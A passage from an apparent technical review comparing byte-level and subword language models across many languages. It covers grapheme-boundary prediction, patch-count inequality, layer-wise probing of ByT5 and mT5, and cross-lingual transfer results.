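To see how much this matters in ordinary text, Kim trained small boundary predictors to mark every grapheme cluster in 17 languages. The languages use 13 scripts from the Brahmic family, which includes Devanagari, Thai and Burmese. Each predictor was a one-layer recurrent network that used H-Net's cosine rule for placing boundaries. Kim trained the predictors on identical stretches of web text and tested them on FLORES-200, at 2.36 million positions between adjacent characters. The error below is the average of two rates: how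 often the predictor missed a boundary between clusters, and how often it cut between characters within a cluster.

| Encoding | One byte ahead | Two bytes ahead | Three bytes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | 8.76% | 6.37% | 0.20% |
| UBE, low byte first | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.19% |
| UBE, high byte first | 8.62% | 0.18% | 0.20% |

UBE also shortens text in these languages by nearly a third, which might have made the task easier. The encoding in the last row controls for this because it produces text of the same length as UBE but reverses the two bytes of each UTF-16 pair. With one byte of lookahead, its error is almost as high as UTF-8's. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from byte order.

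Kim also built 17,204 test pairs like कि and कम, with identical text up to the decision and opposite correct answers. With one byte of lookahead, the UBE predictors got every pair right. Predictors using the other two encodings cannot get both answers right in any pair, because both continuations begin with the same byte. UBE introduced a new kind of error by placing boundaries inside characters at 0.19% of possible positions. A simple rule could remove these boundaries.

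In Korean and Chinese, every cluster in the test sentences was a single character, so finding clusters was trivial. Kim instead had the predictors reproduce only the Qwen3 tokenizer's cuts that fall between clusters. With one byte of lookahead, they made 73% fewer errors with UBE than with UTF-8 in Korean and 35% fewer in Chinese. On the same task in Hindi, errors fell from 67.2 per thousand characters with UTF-8 to 0.3 with UBE.

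UTF-8 thus puts many Asian scripts at a disadvantage that byte counts do not capture. The disadvantage is easy to remove, since UTF-8 did just as well when the predictor could use the next three bytes. Kim tested small predictors, with two or three training runs per setting, and did not train a language model with the new encoding. He also does not assume that grapheme clusters are the best units for a model. The experiment shows which boundaries a predictor can find, but not whether finding them would help the trunk represent word meanings.

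### The cuts that Bwen-8B inherited

If a converted model learns bad boundaries, that is a bigger problem than limited lookahead. In Kim's audit, Bwen-8B kept between 97.07% (Assamese) and 99.99% (Gujarati and Tamil) of the Qwen3 tokenizer's cuts after conversion in the 18 heavily fragmented languages. It kept fewer in some languages that the tokenizer handles better, with 83% in Russian and 89% in Thai.

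Many of these cuts fall inside what a reader would see as one character. Across all 22 languages in the audit, the tokenizer split 99.89% of clusters of several Unicode characters, and Bwen split 99.49%. Switching to bytes barely changed how finely the text was split before it reached the trunk.

Kim expresses the resulting gap as a ratio to English. The Qwen3 tokenizer produces 1.28 tokens per Unicode character over the 17 Brahmic-script languages and 0.21 in English, a ratio of 6.10. Bwen's patches give a ratio of 6.19. Kim then deleted every tokenizer cut that fell inside a grapheme cluster (a written character) and kept the others. This removed 63% of the units in the 17 languages and none in English, and the ratio dropped to 2.25. More than half of the excess over English therefore came from cuts inside clusters. The rest came from cuts between clusters, where the vocabulary lacks the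 longer word or fragment.

Both ratios count units per character, but languages differ in how many characters they need for the same content. FLORES-200 consists of translations, so Kim's totals can also be compared for equal content. The 17 languages average about 178,800 tokens for sentences that take 27,600 in English, a ratio of 6.5. Deleting the cuts inside clusters lowers the ratio to 2.4, somewhat below these languages' average byte premium of about 2.9. However, Kim did not train a model on the reduced set of boundaries.

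When Kim removed Bwen's suffix embeddings without retraining the model, the number of Burmese patches fell from 246,611 to 20,373. The number of English patches rose from 27,149 to 49,290, more than twice the new Burmese count. The balance between languages therefore depends strongly on these embeddings, though removing them from a trained model can't show where Bwen would put boundaries if it had never had them.

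### Entropy patches in eleven languages

One concern about BLT is that its entropy model cuts text in rare languages into many short patches. In *Equity with Efficiency*, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) measured this in English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia.

They trained BLT's entropy model on a million sentences in roughly the proportions found on the web. About 605,000 were in English, 130,000 in Indonesian, 1,349 in Burmese and 236 in Lao. They then counted patches on the FLORES sentences and did the same for three other methods. The figures are averages relative to English:

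| Method | All ten languages | Latin script | Abugidas |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLT, entropy patches | 2.87 | 2.36 | 3.38 |
| Ordinary byte-pair encoding | 1.73 | 1.30 | 2.18 |
| MYTE | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| Parity-aware byte-pair encoding | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.22 |

Abugidas are scripts that attach vowel signs to consonants. The abugida languages here are Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai, and the Latin-script languages are Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Entropy patches were the least equal of the four methods and clearly less equal than the ordinary tokenizer. Raising the average patch size from 4.5 to 8 bytes made them slightly more unequal, with an overall ratio of 3.06.

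BLT split abugida text into more patches than English text mainly because abugida text has more bytes. By Kim's byte counts, Burmese, Khmer, Tamil and Thai have an average byte premium of about 3.2. By the formula above, their patch premium of 3.38 then implies that their patches contained nearly as many bytes as English ones.

The Latin-script languages did worse by this measure. Italian, Tok Pisin and Tumbuka, which also use the Latin script, have byte premiums between 1.19 and 1.32 in the tables of Petrov and colleagues. If the four languages here have similar byte premiums, a patch premium of 2.36 means that their patches were about half as long as English ones. The averages imply a patch premium of about 2.4 for Chinese, the one language in neither group. Since Chinese has a byte premium of 0.93, its patches were about two fifths as long as English ones.

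So entropy patching split other languages into shorter patches than English, but mostly languages whose text did not take many bytes. An unfamiliar script is a poor explanation for short patches in Malay. Lee and colleagues also found no statistically significant effect of script type on the ratios (p = 0.09), although nine languages are too few to rule one out.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the entropy model was trained on too little text in the smaller languages. This is plausible because translations of a sentence carry roughly the same information. A model that predicted every language equally well should therefore have high entropy at about the same number of points in each translation, however many bytes each one takes. But Lee and colleagues did not retrain the entropy model on balanced data, so the cause remains an inference.

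Even balanced data might not be enough. For *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025), Arnett, Chang and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages. Even when trained on the same amount of text with the same vocabulary size, the tokenizers produced very different numbers of tokens for the same content. The share of spaces in a language's text was one of the better predictors of the difference. These were subword tokenizers, and it is untested whether entropy models behave the same way.

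### Chinese in H-Net and 200 languages in Scratchpad Patching

H-Net's Chinese results are encouraging. A text of 1,000 bytes in English takes about 930 bytes in Chinese. At Hwang and colleagues' averages of 5.8 bytes per H-Net patch and 3.6 bytes per Llama 3 token, the Chinese text would take roughly 160 patches or 260 tokens. The English text would take about 220 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, at 4.6 bytes per token. These averages come from different texts, so the comparison is rough.

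That H-Net was trained only on Chinese, however, so it had to meet its target patch length in just one language. A multilingual H-Net has to meet its target on average across all its training data, so it could use long patches in English and short ones in Khmer. The Chinese model shows that learned boundaries can suit a language without spaces, but not how one predictor would treat several languages.

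Zheng and colleagues made the broadest comparison of predictions, ranking their models by bits per byte within each of the 200 languages in FLORES-200. Ranking within a language avoids the problem that a byte carries different amounts of content in different languages. The plain byte model, which has no patches, had the best average rank and ranked most consistently. The subword model ranked poorly, although it had beaten the byte model on the English benchmarks. Scratchpads, the temporary trunk updates inside a patch, improved the average rank of the patch models, but they still ranked below the plain byte model.

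This somewhat supports the view that the vocabulary limits performance in other languages, at least in prediction. It also suggests that patches reduce performance outside English. But although all the models trained on the same amount of text, the plain byte model runs its trunk on every byte and so uses about four times as much computation per byte as the subword model. The extra computation could explain some of its advantage. An average rank also doesn't show how large the differences are or which languages they affect, and each model had only one training run.

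### Making the patches equal

If neither bytes nor learned boundaries produce equal counts, a designer can make them the goal. MAGNET, by Ahia and colleagues, does this with a separate boundary predictor and target patch length for each script. Targets of 5 bytes for English, 10 for Russian and 20 for Telugu, which match the average word length, would give each language about one patch per word. In the formula above, MAGNET makes $p_L$ grow in step with $BP_L$. Arnett and colleagues describe the resulting segmentation as more equitable.

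One target per script works if languages that share a script have similar byte lengths. Kim's counts suggest that this is true for Devanagari, where Hindi, Nepali and Marathi differ by only about 5% on the same sentences. The Latin script covers far more languages, and a shared predictor could still learn longer units for English than for Tagalog while meeting its target on average. Separate predictors don't solve the hidden boundary problem either because, as Kim points out, the vowel sign and the letter that look alike in UTF-8 come from the same script and so go to the same predictor.

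MYTE, by Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), changes the bytes themselves by giving codes to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "walk" and "-ed", whereas UTF-8 gives codes to characters. The program Morfessor finds 4,096 morphemes in each language by statistical analysis, and MYTE replaces their byte strings with shorter ones. According to Lee and colleagues, this shortened text in all 99 languages that Limisiewicz and colleagues tested, by 1% in Chinese and Vietnamese and by nearly 70% in Burmese. The worst ratio to English fell from 3.5 to 1.7. In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, the average ratio was 1.23, compared with 2.87 for entropy patches.

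MYTE gets its equality across languages by reintroducing a vocabulary, with 4,096 morphemes for each language, so it is a poor test of what happens without one. It also produces long sequences. Lee and colleagues' training text came to 269 billion units in MYTE, compared with 82 billion in parity-aware byte-pair encoding, a subword method that treated languages about as evenly.

The most direct experiment on learned boundaries would add a penalty for unequal patch counts, then remove it during training. If the inequality returned, the prediction task itself would favour unequal patches, but if the counts stayed equal, the inequality would be more of an accident of training. *H-Net dynamic-chunking pilot models*, a release of 31 small H-Net checkpoints, includes such runs. Each model has 22.5 million parameters and trained for 6,000 steps. Three runs have no parity penalty, three have one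 computed on sentences with matched content, three have a stronger one, and three have a penalty that the developers removed partway through training.

The release contains no results for any of the parity runs, including those in which the penalty was removed. It also has only the final weights of each run, so the state of those models just before the removal is lost. It is still unknown whether a learned boundary predictor returns to unequal patches after the penalty is removed.

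### What equal patch counts would show about concepts

If a model divided Hindi and English into equal numbers of patches, its trunk would use the same number of positions for each language. If Hindi meanings still formed later than English ones, the number of trunk positions could not be the reason, and script, data or the distance between the languages would become more likely causes. If the gap closed, the explanation would be less certain. Hindi patches would contain more bytes than English ones, so the local encoder would do more of the processing before the trunk, and a researcher who measured depth only in the trunk would miss it.

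Equal counts also don't guarantee that the patches are comparable units. A model could divide पानी and "water" into two patches each and still cut the Hindi word in the middle of a character. In the H-Net pilot models, learned boundaries matched morpheme boundaries no better than random boundaries placed at the same rate. When the developers used activation patching, copying spans that lined up with the patches had no clearly larger effect than copying spans that cut across them, in any of 28 comparisons. Information seemed to be spread over neighbouring patches. These models are tiny, and their trunks improved predictions by only about 0.07 bits per byte, so larger ones may behave differently.

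Lee and colleagues found that methods can come similarly close to treating languages equally and still perform differently. They trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with each method on the same text. MYTE and parity-aware byte-pair encoding had almost the same average ratio to English (1.23 and 1.24). In translation from English, MYTE scored 14.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and the parity-aware model scored 11.4. The parity-aware model was better at choosing the right ending for a story, scoring 56.7% against MYTE's 50.6%, which is close to guessing. MYTE also took more than three times as long to train because its sequences were longer.

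BLT had the most unequal patches of the four, and its average translation score was below that of ordinary byte-pair encoding. Yet it did better when translating into Tamil, Burmese, Khmer and Lao, on both BLEU and a character-based measure. Neither model translated well into these languages, as all the BLEU scores were very low (1.5 against 0.8 for Lao). Still, BLT's advantage is the opposite of what a simple link between equal counts and performance would predict, because the abugidas had a patch premium of 3.38 in BLT and a token premium of 2.18 in the ordinary tokenizer.

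None of these studies measured whether the models represent "water" and पानी in the same way. A model could use one representation for a concept in both languages even if Hindi takes three times as many patches as English, provided that it combines the patches early enough. It could also represent the same concept differently in two languages with equal patch counts.

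## Does meaning form later in models that start from bytes?

Unequal piece counts can hold back concept sharing only if a word in more pieces takes more layers to acquire a meaning. Starting from bytes could delay meaning in two ways. Every language might lose the same number of layers, since every word now arrives in more pieces, or some languages might lose more layers than others. If $d_L$ is the depth of emergence of a concept in language $L$, the delay for that language is

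$$D_L = d_L^{\text{byte}} - d_L^{\text{subword}}$$

Suppose that starting from bytes moves the layer where the meaning of "water" forms from 3 to 5, and the layer for पानी from 6 to 8. This common delay of two layers leaves Hindi three layers behind English. If पानी moves to layer 10 instead, the delay is unequal and the gap grows to five layers. The delay could also be smaller for Hindi, because a subword tokenizer may already have split its words finely.

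Any comparison of a byte model with a subword model, even in English alone, can reveal a delay that all languages share. Only a delay that differs between languages matters for the argument about fragmentation, and detecting it requires layer-by-layer results from several languages.

### Grammar in mT5 and ByT5

Dang and colleagues looked for grammatical information in the layers of mT5-Base and ByT5-Base, using 43 tasks in 17 languages. In each task, a probe predicts the number, case, gender or tense of one word in a sentence from the word's hidden state. They trained a probe at every layer, including the input embeddings, on 2,000 examples per task and tested it on 200.

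Dang and colleagues took each word's representation from its last token in mT5 and its last byte in ByT5. Averaging over all of a word's tokens or bytes instead lowered accuracy by six or seven points in both models. Many of these languages mark grammar at the ends of words, which may partly explain the drop.

At the final layer, the two models were almost level, with an average accuracy of 82.57% for mT5 and 82.86% for ByT5. Some languages differed much more:

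| Language and property | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, average of three tasks | 67.83 | 87.50 |
| Hindi case | 13.00 | 81.58 |
| Hindi gender | 95.50 | 90.74 |
| Hindi number | 95.00 | 90.95 |
| Turkish, average of two tasks | 94.78 | 83.69 |
| Turkish case | 95.57 | 72.88 |
| Turkish number | 94.00 | 89.32 |
| Arabic case (the only Arabic task) | 66.17 | 49.25 |

ByT5's large lead in the Hindi average comes entirely from the case task, as mT5 did better on gender and number. The case task has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50% if both were equally common. mT5's score of 13% is so far below this that it probably reflects a fault in the run. In Russian, mT5's 8.46% on gender and ByT5's 9.59% on tense look equally suspect, since each task has three possible answers. Without these three tasks, mT5 averages 85.9% and ByT5 84.1%.

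Dang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so they had no repeat runs to help them catch such faults. Their individual ByT5 scores also average 82.26%, slightly below the mean they report. The safest reading is that both models end up with about the same amount of grammatical information. Grammatical case in Turkish is the clearest exception. Arabic has only one task, so it is weak evidence either way.

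### Later by which measure?

Dang and colleagues also conclude that ByT5 learns morphology, the grammatical structure of words, in later layers than mT5. Accuracy rose considerably after ByT5's embedding layer in every language and task. The rise was less visible in mT5 because its embeddings already held more of the morphological information.

Much of this difference follows from the input. Before the first layer, the state at the last byte of a word contains only that byte. For "cats" this is "s", a useful clue to the plural. For पानी it is 80 in hexadecimal, which is also the last byte of the Russian letter р and the Chinese character 一 ("one"). ByT5 therefore needs at least one layer to combine bytes into the information that mT5 may get from its embedding table, but this doesn't show that it needs many. Dang and colleagues describe ByT5 as capturing morphology in its early layers. They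 set no accuracy threshold, so their results don't give the delay as a number of layers.

Even with such a number, the answer would depend on how one counts. ByT5-Base has 18 encoder layers and mT5-Base has 12. Here is an invented case in which a concept emerges one layer later in ByT5:

| | mT5-Base | ByT5-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of emergence | 4 | 5 |
| Share of encoder depth | 33% | 28% |
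| Encoder layers left | 8 | 13 |

Meaning forms later in ByT5 than in mT5 by layer number, but earlier as a share of depth. It would form later on both measures only if ByT5's layer number were more than one and a half times mT5's. Layer number is the better measure of how much processing it takes to assemble a word. But the worry about fragmentation is that assembling words leaves too few layers for everything else, so the last row, which shows the layers left, matters most for that question. In this example, ByT5 has more layers left than mT5 has in its whole encoder.

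The probes also tested grammar, which a classifier can often read from spelling. As a control, Dang and colleagues used fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. It has no stack of layers, but still averaged 77.52%.

Grammar may be a poor marker of depth in subword models too. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 of them, including mT5-Base, across six languages. The probes could read inflection, the part of a word's form that marks grammar, at nearly every depth. Other probes identified the dictionary word behind each form, such as "walk" behind "walked", which is closer to meaning. Their accuracy in the early layers was between 80% and 100%. To check whether the probes had simply memorised their training words, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. Subtracting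 its accuracy left 40 to 60 percentage points for inflection but almost nothing for dictionary words. A probe for word identity can therefore appear to succeed in the first layer even if the model has not yet formed any meaning there.

Models that read text as images also have no vocabulary. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) compares these pixel models with XLM-R, a multilingual subword encoder, on grammar probes in Arabic, Greek, Turkish, Spanish and Russian. XLM-R reached high accuracy in its early layers. The pixel models started low and improved with depth, and the largest caught up in the deeper layers. This is consistent with a delay common across languages, since it appears in Spanish as well as in languages with other scripts. But pixel models also have to learn to recognise shapes, so the size of their delay is weak evidence about byte-level models.

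### Word-like groups in a byte transformer

In an October 2026 study, Wang and colleagues had a 28-layer byte transformer copy words without spaces, and attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of the words. The test used ten English phrases of six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily". Because the words are the same length, their boundaries line up when the researchers average the results.

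The model had therefore found word-like units without spaces to mark them. It is less clear how much its layers contributed, because the model, like BLT, adds hashed embeddings for short byte strings to its input, here five to eight bytes long. Every word in the test has five bytes. At the final "s" of "quietbirds", the five-byte lookup is for "birds", while one byte earlier it is for "tbird", which is probably rare in the training data. The ends of words may attract attention because their input embeddings already identify the word. Using longer words, or a model without the lookup, would make a better test.

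The pooling experiment asks whether later layers can work with groups instead of single bytes. Wang and colleagues cut the text into short spans using the prediction errors of a smaller byte model, ran a block of layers on the mean state of each span and added the resulting change back to the original byte states:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i = \mathbf{h}_i + \Delta_{j(i)}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the state of byte $i$ before the block, and $\Delta_{j(i)}$ is the change the block made to the latest span completed by that byte. Pooling layers 21 to 27 did little harm to the byte-level model, but pooling at almost any depth harmed the subword model.

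This doesn't reveal the layer where a word's meaning first forms, because pooling fails as long as the model still needs separate states for separate bytes, and it may need them for spelling long after it has recognised the word. For example, a meaning could form in layer 5 and pooling could still do harm until layer 17. Successful pooling in layers 21 to 27 shows only that the grouping was complete by then. The individual byte states also bypass the pooled layers, so the averaged states don't have to carry all the information.

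The contrast with the subword model is also weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues pooled about four units at a time in both models. Four bytes are usually less than an English word, but four subword tokens averaged about 18 bytes on their training text, or roughly three words, so the subword model lost far more detail. Pooling 18 bytes at a time in the byte model would have been a closer match.

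The phrases and text benchmarks were in English. The training data came from ClimbMix, which Edman and Fraser (2026) also used in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* for experiments they describe as limited to English. The study by Wang and colleagues is therefore evidence about how a byte model handles English, and can't show whether Hindi words form groups at the same depth.

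Edman and Fraser come closer to measuring how many byte layers a model needs before it can work on words. They built 12-layer models with six layers that process every byte and six that process only one position per word. With one byte layer before the word layers and five after, the model averaged 37.7% on three general benchmarks. The average rose to 38.9% with three before and three after, and to 40.5% with five before and one after. A model that processed every byte in all 12 layers averaged 41.2%.

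More byte layers at the start helped, as expected if assembly takes several layers. However, a model with ten word layers and a single byte layer at each end reached 39.8%, so word layers can apparently complete some of the assembly. The models are small, and the differences between them are slight. Moving layers to the front also takes them away from the end, where they help turn words back into bytes.

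*MrT5* (2024) describes a variant of ByT5 with a gate after one fixed encoder layer. The gate keeps some byte positions and drops the rest, so the layers before it have to gather the useful information into the positions that remain. Training copies with the gate at successively earlier layers until accuracy fell could set a firmer limit on how early a model can combine bytes when training forces it to, though it wouldn't show how early ByT5 does so by itself.

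### The inner lexicon of subword models

Researchers know more about how subword models assemble words. Kaplan and colleagues use "inner lexicon" to mean the set of words a model can recognise from their pieces, including words not in its vocabulary. In Llama 2-7B, the last token of a word attends strongly to the word's earlier tokens in the first two or three layers, and then this attention drops by up to 90%. Over the next few layers, feed-forward steps add a representation of the whole word at the last token. Kaplan and colleagues could usually decode the word from that position after three to five layers, though some words took up to 15.

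They tested whether the model depends on these feed-forward updates by removing them. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and deleted the updates that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random updates made almost no difference. In another test, the model had to name the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It was right 88% of the time with no deletions, 74% after random deletions, and 41% after they deleted the updates that carried the country's name. The model therefore uses the assembled word to answer, at least for English words that also exist as single tokens.

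The position of the splits matters as well as their number. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model continued much as it would after the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted endings such as "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word. In a byte model, every word ends in a piece as uninformative as that "d", so the model has to learn to connect the last byte to the ones before it.

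Subword models can do something similar when given single characters in place of their usual tokens. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that the models rebuild representations of whole words, helped by early-layer attention among the characters of each word, and rely on them to understand the text. However, these models had already learned the words from training on subwords, while a byte model has to learn the words and their spelling from bytes alone.

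Busigin and Pinter found that assembly takes place mainly in the first 6% to 30% of layers across twelve subword models, whereas the byte transformer tolerated pooling only after about 60%. The difference does not measure a delay, because the first figure marks where a model has rebuilt a word and the second marks where it can do without separate bytes.

### Extra positions are extra computation

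A byte model also does more computation on each word per layer, because its sequences are longer. It processes "water" at five positions, where a subword model may use one. If a meaning forms two layers later in the byte model, that model has done more computation on the word by then than the subword model had when the meaning formed there.

Wang and colleagues found that byte models made better predictions than subword models with the same number of parameters. At about one billion parameters, the byte model averaged 54.3% on 21 question-answering tasks and the subword model 52.8%. At about three billion, the scores were 58.6% and 56.8%. At equal training compute, however, the subword models made better predictions. The comparison of predictions at equal parameters also somewhat favors the byte models, because only they had the hashed embeddings and an initial training phase that took in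 four bytes at a time.

Wang and colleagues tested whether extra computation explained the byte models' advantage by running text through the same stack of layers four times in subword models. This closed most of the gap in predictions, and the subword models then beat the ordinary byte models on question answering at every size. Most of the advantage at equal parameter counts therefore seems to come from computation, and little from the absence of a vocabulary.

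How late a word's meaning forms depends partly on the kind of computation needed to assemble it. Running the stack four times adds sequential steps, while extra positions only let a model do more work in parallel within each layer. If assembling a long word requires a sequence of steps, extra positions can't replace the missing layers. But if information can pass between the pieces in parallel, as Busigin and Pinter found in English words, assembly may take few additional layers.

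### How to measure an unequal delay

There is reasonable but mostly indirect evidence for a delay shared across languages. ByT5 starts with less grammatical information than mT5 and catches up, and byte layers before the word stage improve results in English. There is much less evidence on whether the delay differs between languages.

Dang and colleagues provide one hint, though their results concern grammar, not meaning. In English, Dutch, Portuguese, Spanish, Basque and Hebrew, accuracy was high from the early layers and changed little with depth. Hebrew letters take two bytes each, but the longer byte sequences did not obviously reduce its accuracy. They did not test whether the languages reached their peaks at the same depth.

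Another hint comes from Busigin and Pinter's split English words. The model had largely rebuilt a three-piece word by layer 5 and a six-piece word by layer 6, or about a third of a layer for each extra piece. If the same rate held for bytes, the seven bytes by which पानी exceeds "water" would add two or three layers, a real but modest delay in an 18-layer encoder. The rate may well be different for bytes, since most carry less information than a subword token. Distance also matters. The model needed three layers to tell apart two three-piece words that differed only in the middle piece, and five when they differed in the first.

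Differences in training could make meaning form later for some words than for others, even when the words have the same number of pieces. Mehta and colleagues used assembled hidden states to create new vocabulary entries for Qwen3, but this worked poorly in languages the model does not officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. They suspect the model's hidden states are weaker in those languages. Harrasse and colleagues saw early layers reassembling Arabic words, which may likewise reflect scarce training examples as well as the number of fragments.

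To separate these causes, a researcher could train a byte model and a subword model of equal depth on the same multilingual text. If the depths differed, the result could depend on how the delay was measured. For example, suppose an English concept forms at layer 4 of 12 in the subword model and layer 6 of 18 in the byte model, while the same concept in Hindi forms at layers 6 and 9. The delay is longer in Hindi when counted in layers, but neither language shows a delay as a share of depth.

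The probe should test for a word's meaning, such as whether it names a drink, an animal or a tool, which spelling rarely reveals. The researcher would train it on some words and test it on others, applying it at the end of each word. Every language would have the same number of examples, and Li and Subramani's random labels would serve as a control. The depth of emergence would be the first layer at which the corrected accuracy reaches, for example, 90% of its peak in that language. The researcher would then subtract the English delay from the Hindi delay. A result near zero would mean that bytes delay both languages about equally. A positive result would mean that they delay Hindi more, and a negative one that they reduce its lag behind English.

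If the result is positive, a comparison within the byte model could show why. पानी means "water" but has as many bytes as "refrigerator". The researcher would compare many Hindi words with English words of equal byte length and similar frequency. If the meanings of both emerged at the same layer, byte length would explain the delay. If the Hindi meanings emerged later, the cause would have to be the script, the training data or the language itself.

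## Do byte-level models share more across languages?

A byte model might represent "water" and पानी separately even if both acquire meaning at the same layer, and what it learned about water in English would then not help it in Hindi. Depth and sharing therefore need separate measurements. There is less evidence on sharing in byte models than on depth, and most of the evidence on sharing comes from test scores.

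### Tokens, bytes and pixels through one bottleneck

*Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott, 2026) provides the most careful comparison. It used 1,004 sentences that human translators had put into every language in the study, so each model saw the same content. Of these, 701 were used for training, 99 for validation and 204 for testing. The thirteen languages form three overlapping groups of five. Latin-5 has English, Spanish, Turkish, Indonesian and Swahili. Cyrillic-5 has Russian, Bulgarian, Ukrainian, Serbian and Kazakh. Multiscript-5 has English, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, each in its own script.

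For each group, they trained small encoders from scratch on tokens, bytes or pixels. All had six transformer layers and between 5.6 and 13.8 million parameters. The token models used a new tokenizer for each group, built from Bible translations in that group's five languages, which avoided the disadvantage of an English-heavy vocabulary. The pixel models read each sentence as an image cut into strips 32 pixels wide.

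A sentence takes up more positions as bytes than as tokens, so a byte model has more places to store information. Ziegler and colleagues removed this advantage with a bottleneck that compresses the encoder's whole output into a single vector. They varied the vector's width from 256 numbers down to one.

They then trained the models to give a sentence and its translations similar vectors, using a contrastive loss. If $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the vector of sentence $i$, $P(i)$ is the set of its translations, $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a scaling constant, the usual form of this loss is

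$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp\big(s(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_p)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp\big(s(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_a)/\tau\big)}$$

The loss falls when translations become more similar to one another than to the other sentences in the batch. In the test, each sentence had to find its translation among the 204 test sentences of another language, which guessing would achieve 0.5% of the time. The table gives the share of correct matches at the widest bottleneck, averaged over all language pairs and five training runs:

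| Languages | Tokens | Bytes | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin-5 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Cyrillic-5 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Multiscript-5 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Byte models have a large lead over token models within a script, but almost none across scripts. In Latin-5, narrowing the vector to eight numbers widened the relative lead, with byte models at 0.23 and token models at 0.04. The byte models needed 1.4 to 1.6 times as much training computation as the token models within a script, and 4.2 times as much across scripts.

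### Shared spelling may explain the lead

Turkish, Indonesian and Swahili are not related to English or to one another, yet the byte model matched even the hardest Latin-5 pair 36% of the time. These languages share an alphabet, and with it the spelling of many names and borrowed words. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the byte models use this overlap.

"Moscow" is "Moscú" in Spanish and "Moskova" in Turkish, and all three begin with the same three bytes. A tokenizer could give each spelling its own entry, and the token model would then have to learn from examples that the three name the same city. But the Latin-5 training text has only about 154,000 tokens, fewer than five per entry in a vocabulary of 32,000, so many entries occur rarely or never. In the same text, each of the 256 byte values occurs nearly 2,000 times on average. Some of the byte models' lead may therefore come from the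 tiny training set, and a token model trained on billions of words might close much of the gap.

This help mostly disappears across scripts. "Москва" shares no bytes with "Moscow", and few surface matches remain except numerals and punctuation. Chinese was the hardest language in Multiscript-5 for every type of input. The byte model matched pairs that included Chinese 9% to 13% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% for pairs among the other four languages.

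A separate test also suggests that the byte models' advantage in finding translations came from spelling. Ziegler and colleagues trained the same encoders to sort sentences into seven topics, scored on a scale where guessing gives 0.14 and perfect sorting gives 1. In Latin-5, the token model scored 0.47 and the byte model 0.26. If the byte models had matched translations by representing meaning better, one would expect them to sort topics well too. A more direct check would be to repeat the retrieval test with names and numerals removed from the sentences, but nobody has done this.

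The experiment also can't show whether sharing arises without training on matched translations. The contrastive loss rewards the model for bringing translations together, so the scores measure how easily an encoder learns to match the translations it is given. An ordinary language model is trained only to predict text, so it would learn to represent पानी and "water" similarly only if that helped prediction. To test whether this happens, a researcher would compute retrieval scores such as MEXA from the hidden states of a byte model that had never trained on matched translations.

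### Transfer from English, as it stood in 2022

Cross-lingual transfer measures sharing across languages less directly, here in models that learned mainly by filling in missing text. Researchers fine-tune a multilingual model (train it further) on a task in English alone, then test it in other languages. *A Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Tokenizer-free Multilingual Pretrained Models* (Sun, Fernandes and colleagues, 2022) tests four models this way, all small and old by current standards. The question-answering scores below come from a nine-language version of TyDi QA and measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

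| Model | Input | Trained on English: all nine languages | Trained on English: the eight others | Trained on each language: the same eight | Transfer score as share of own-language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Subwords | 56.51 | 54.4 | 75.4 | 72% |
| CANINE-S | Characters | 37.07 | 33.6 | 68.1 | 49% |
| mT5-Small | Subwords | 38.54 | 35.9 | 69.2 | 52% |
| ByT5-Small | Bytes | 43.09 | 40.4 | 74.0 | 55% |

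ByT5 beats mT5 by 4.5 points in the first column of scores, but most of this lead seems to reflect a better small model rather than the improved transfer that readers have inferred from results like this. ByT5 also scores higher when the models train directly on each language, where no transfer is needed. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each model's transfer score by its score after training on data in the language itself. By that rough measure, the two models are nearly level. Sun and colleagues suspect that ByT5's deeper encoder helps explain its higher scores.

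CANINE and mBERT allow a cleaner comparison, since both have 12 main layers and were trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. CANINE transferred much worse than mBERT. The version of CANINE that never trained on subword targets averaged 36.83, almost the same as CANINE-S, so those targets don't explain the result.

ByT5's results relative to mT5 also varied by language. ByT5 led by 13 points in Arabic and 9 in Russian but trailed by almost 7 in Bengali. On XNLI, a test in 15 languages of whether one sentence follows from another, ByT5 did better in all but Hindi, Thai and Urdu. Bengali, Hindi and Thai characters take three bytes each, so the pattern partly fits the view that using bytes shifts the gap to other languages. But Chinese characters also take three bytes, and ByT5 was slightly ahead in Chinese.

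In a larger-scale test, Pagnoni and colleagues also compared their 8-billion-parameter BLT with its Llama 3 counterpart on translation between English and 27 other languages. BLT scored about two BLEU points higher when translating into English and half a point higher when translating from English. The two models scored similarly in widely used languages, and BLT's advantage was largest in languages with little text. Better translation into English suggests that BLT captured more of the source text's meaning, but it could have done so by assembling rare words more reliably, without sharing more of its representations with English.

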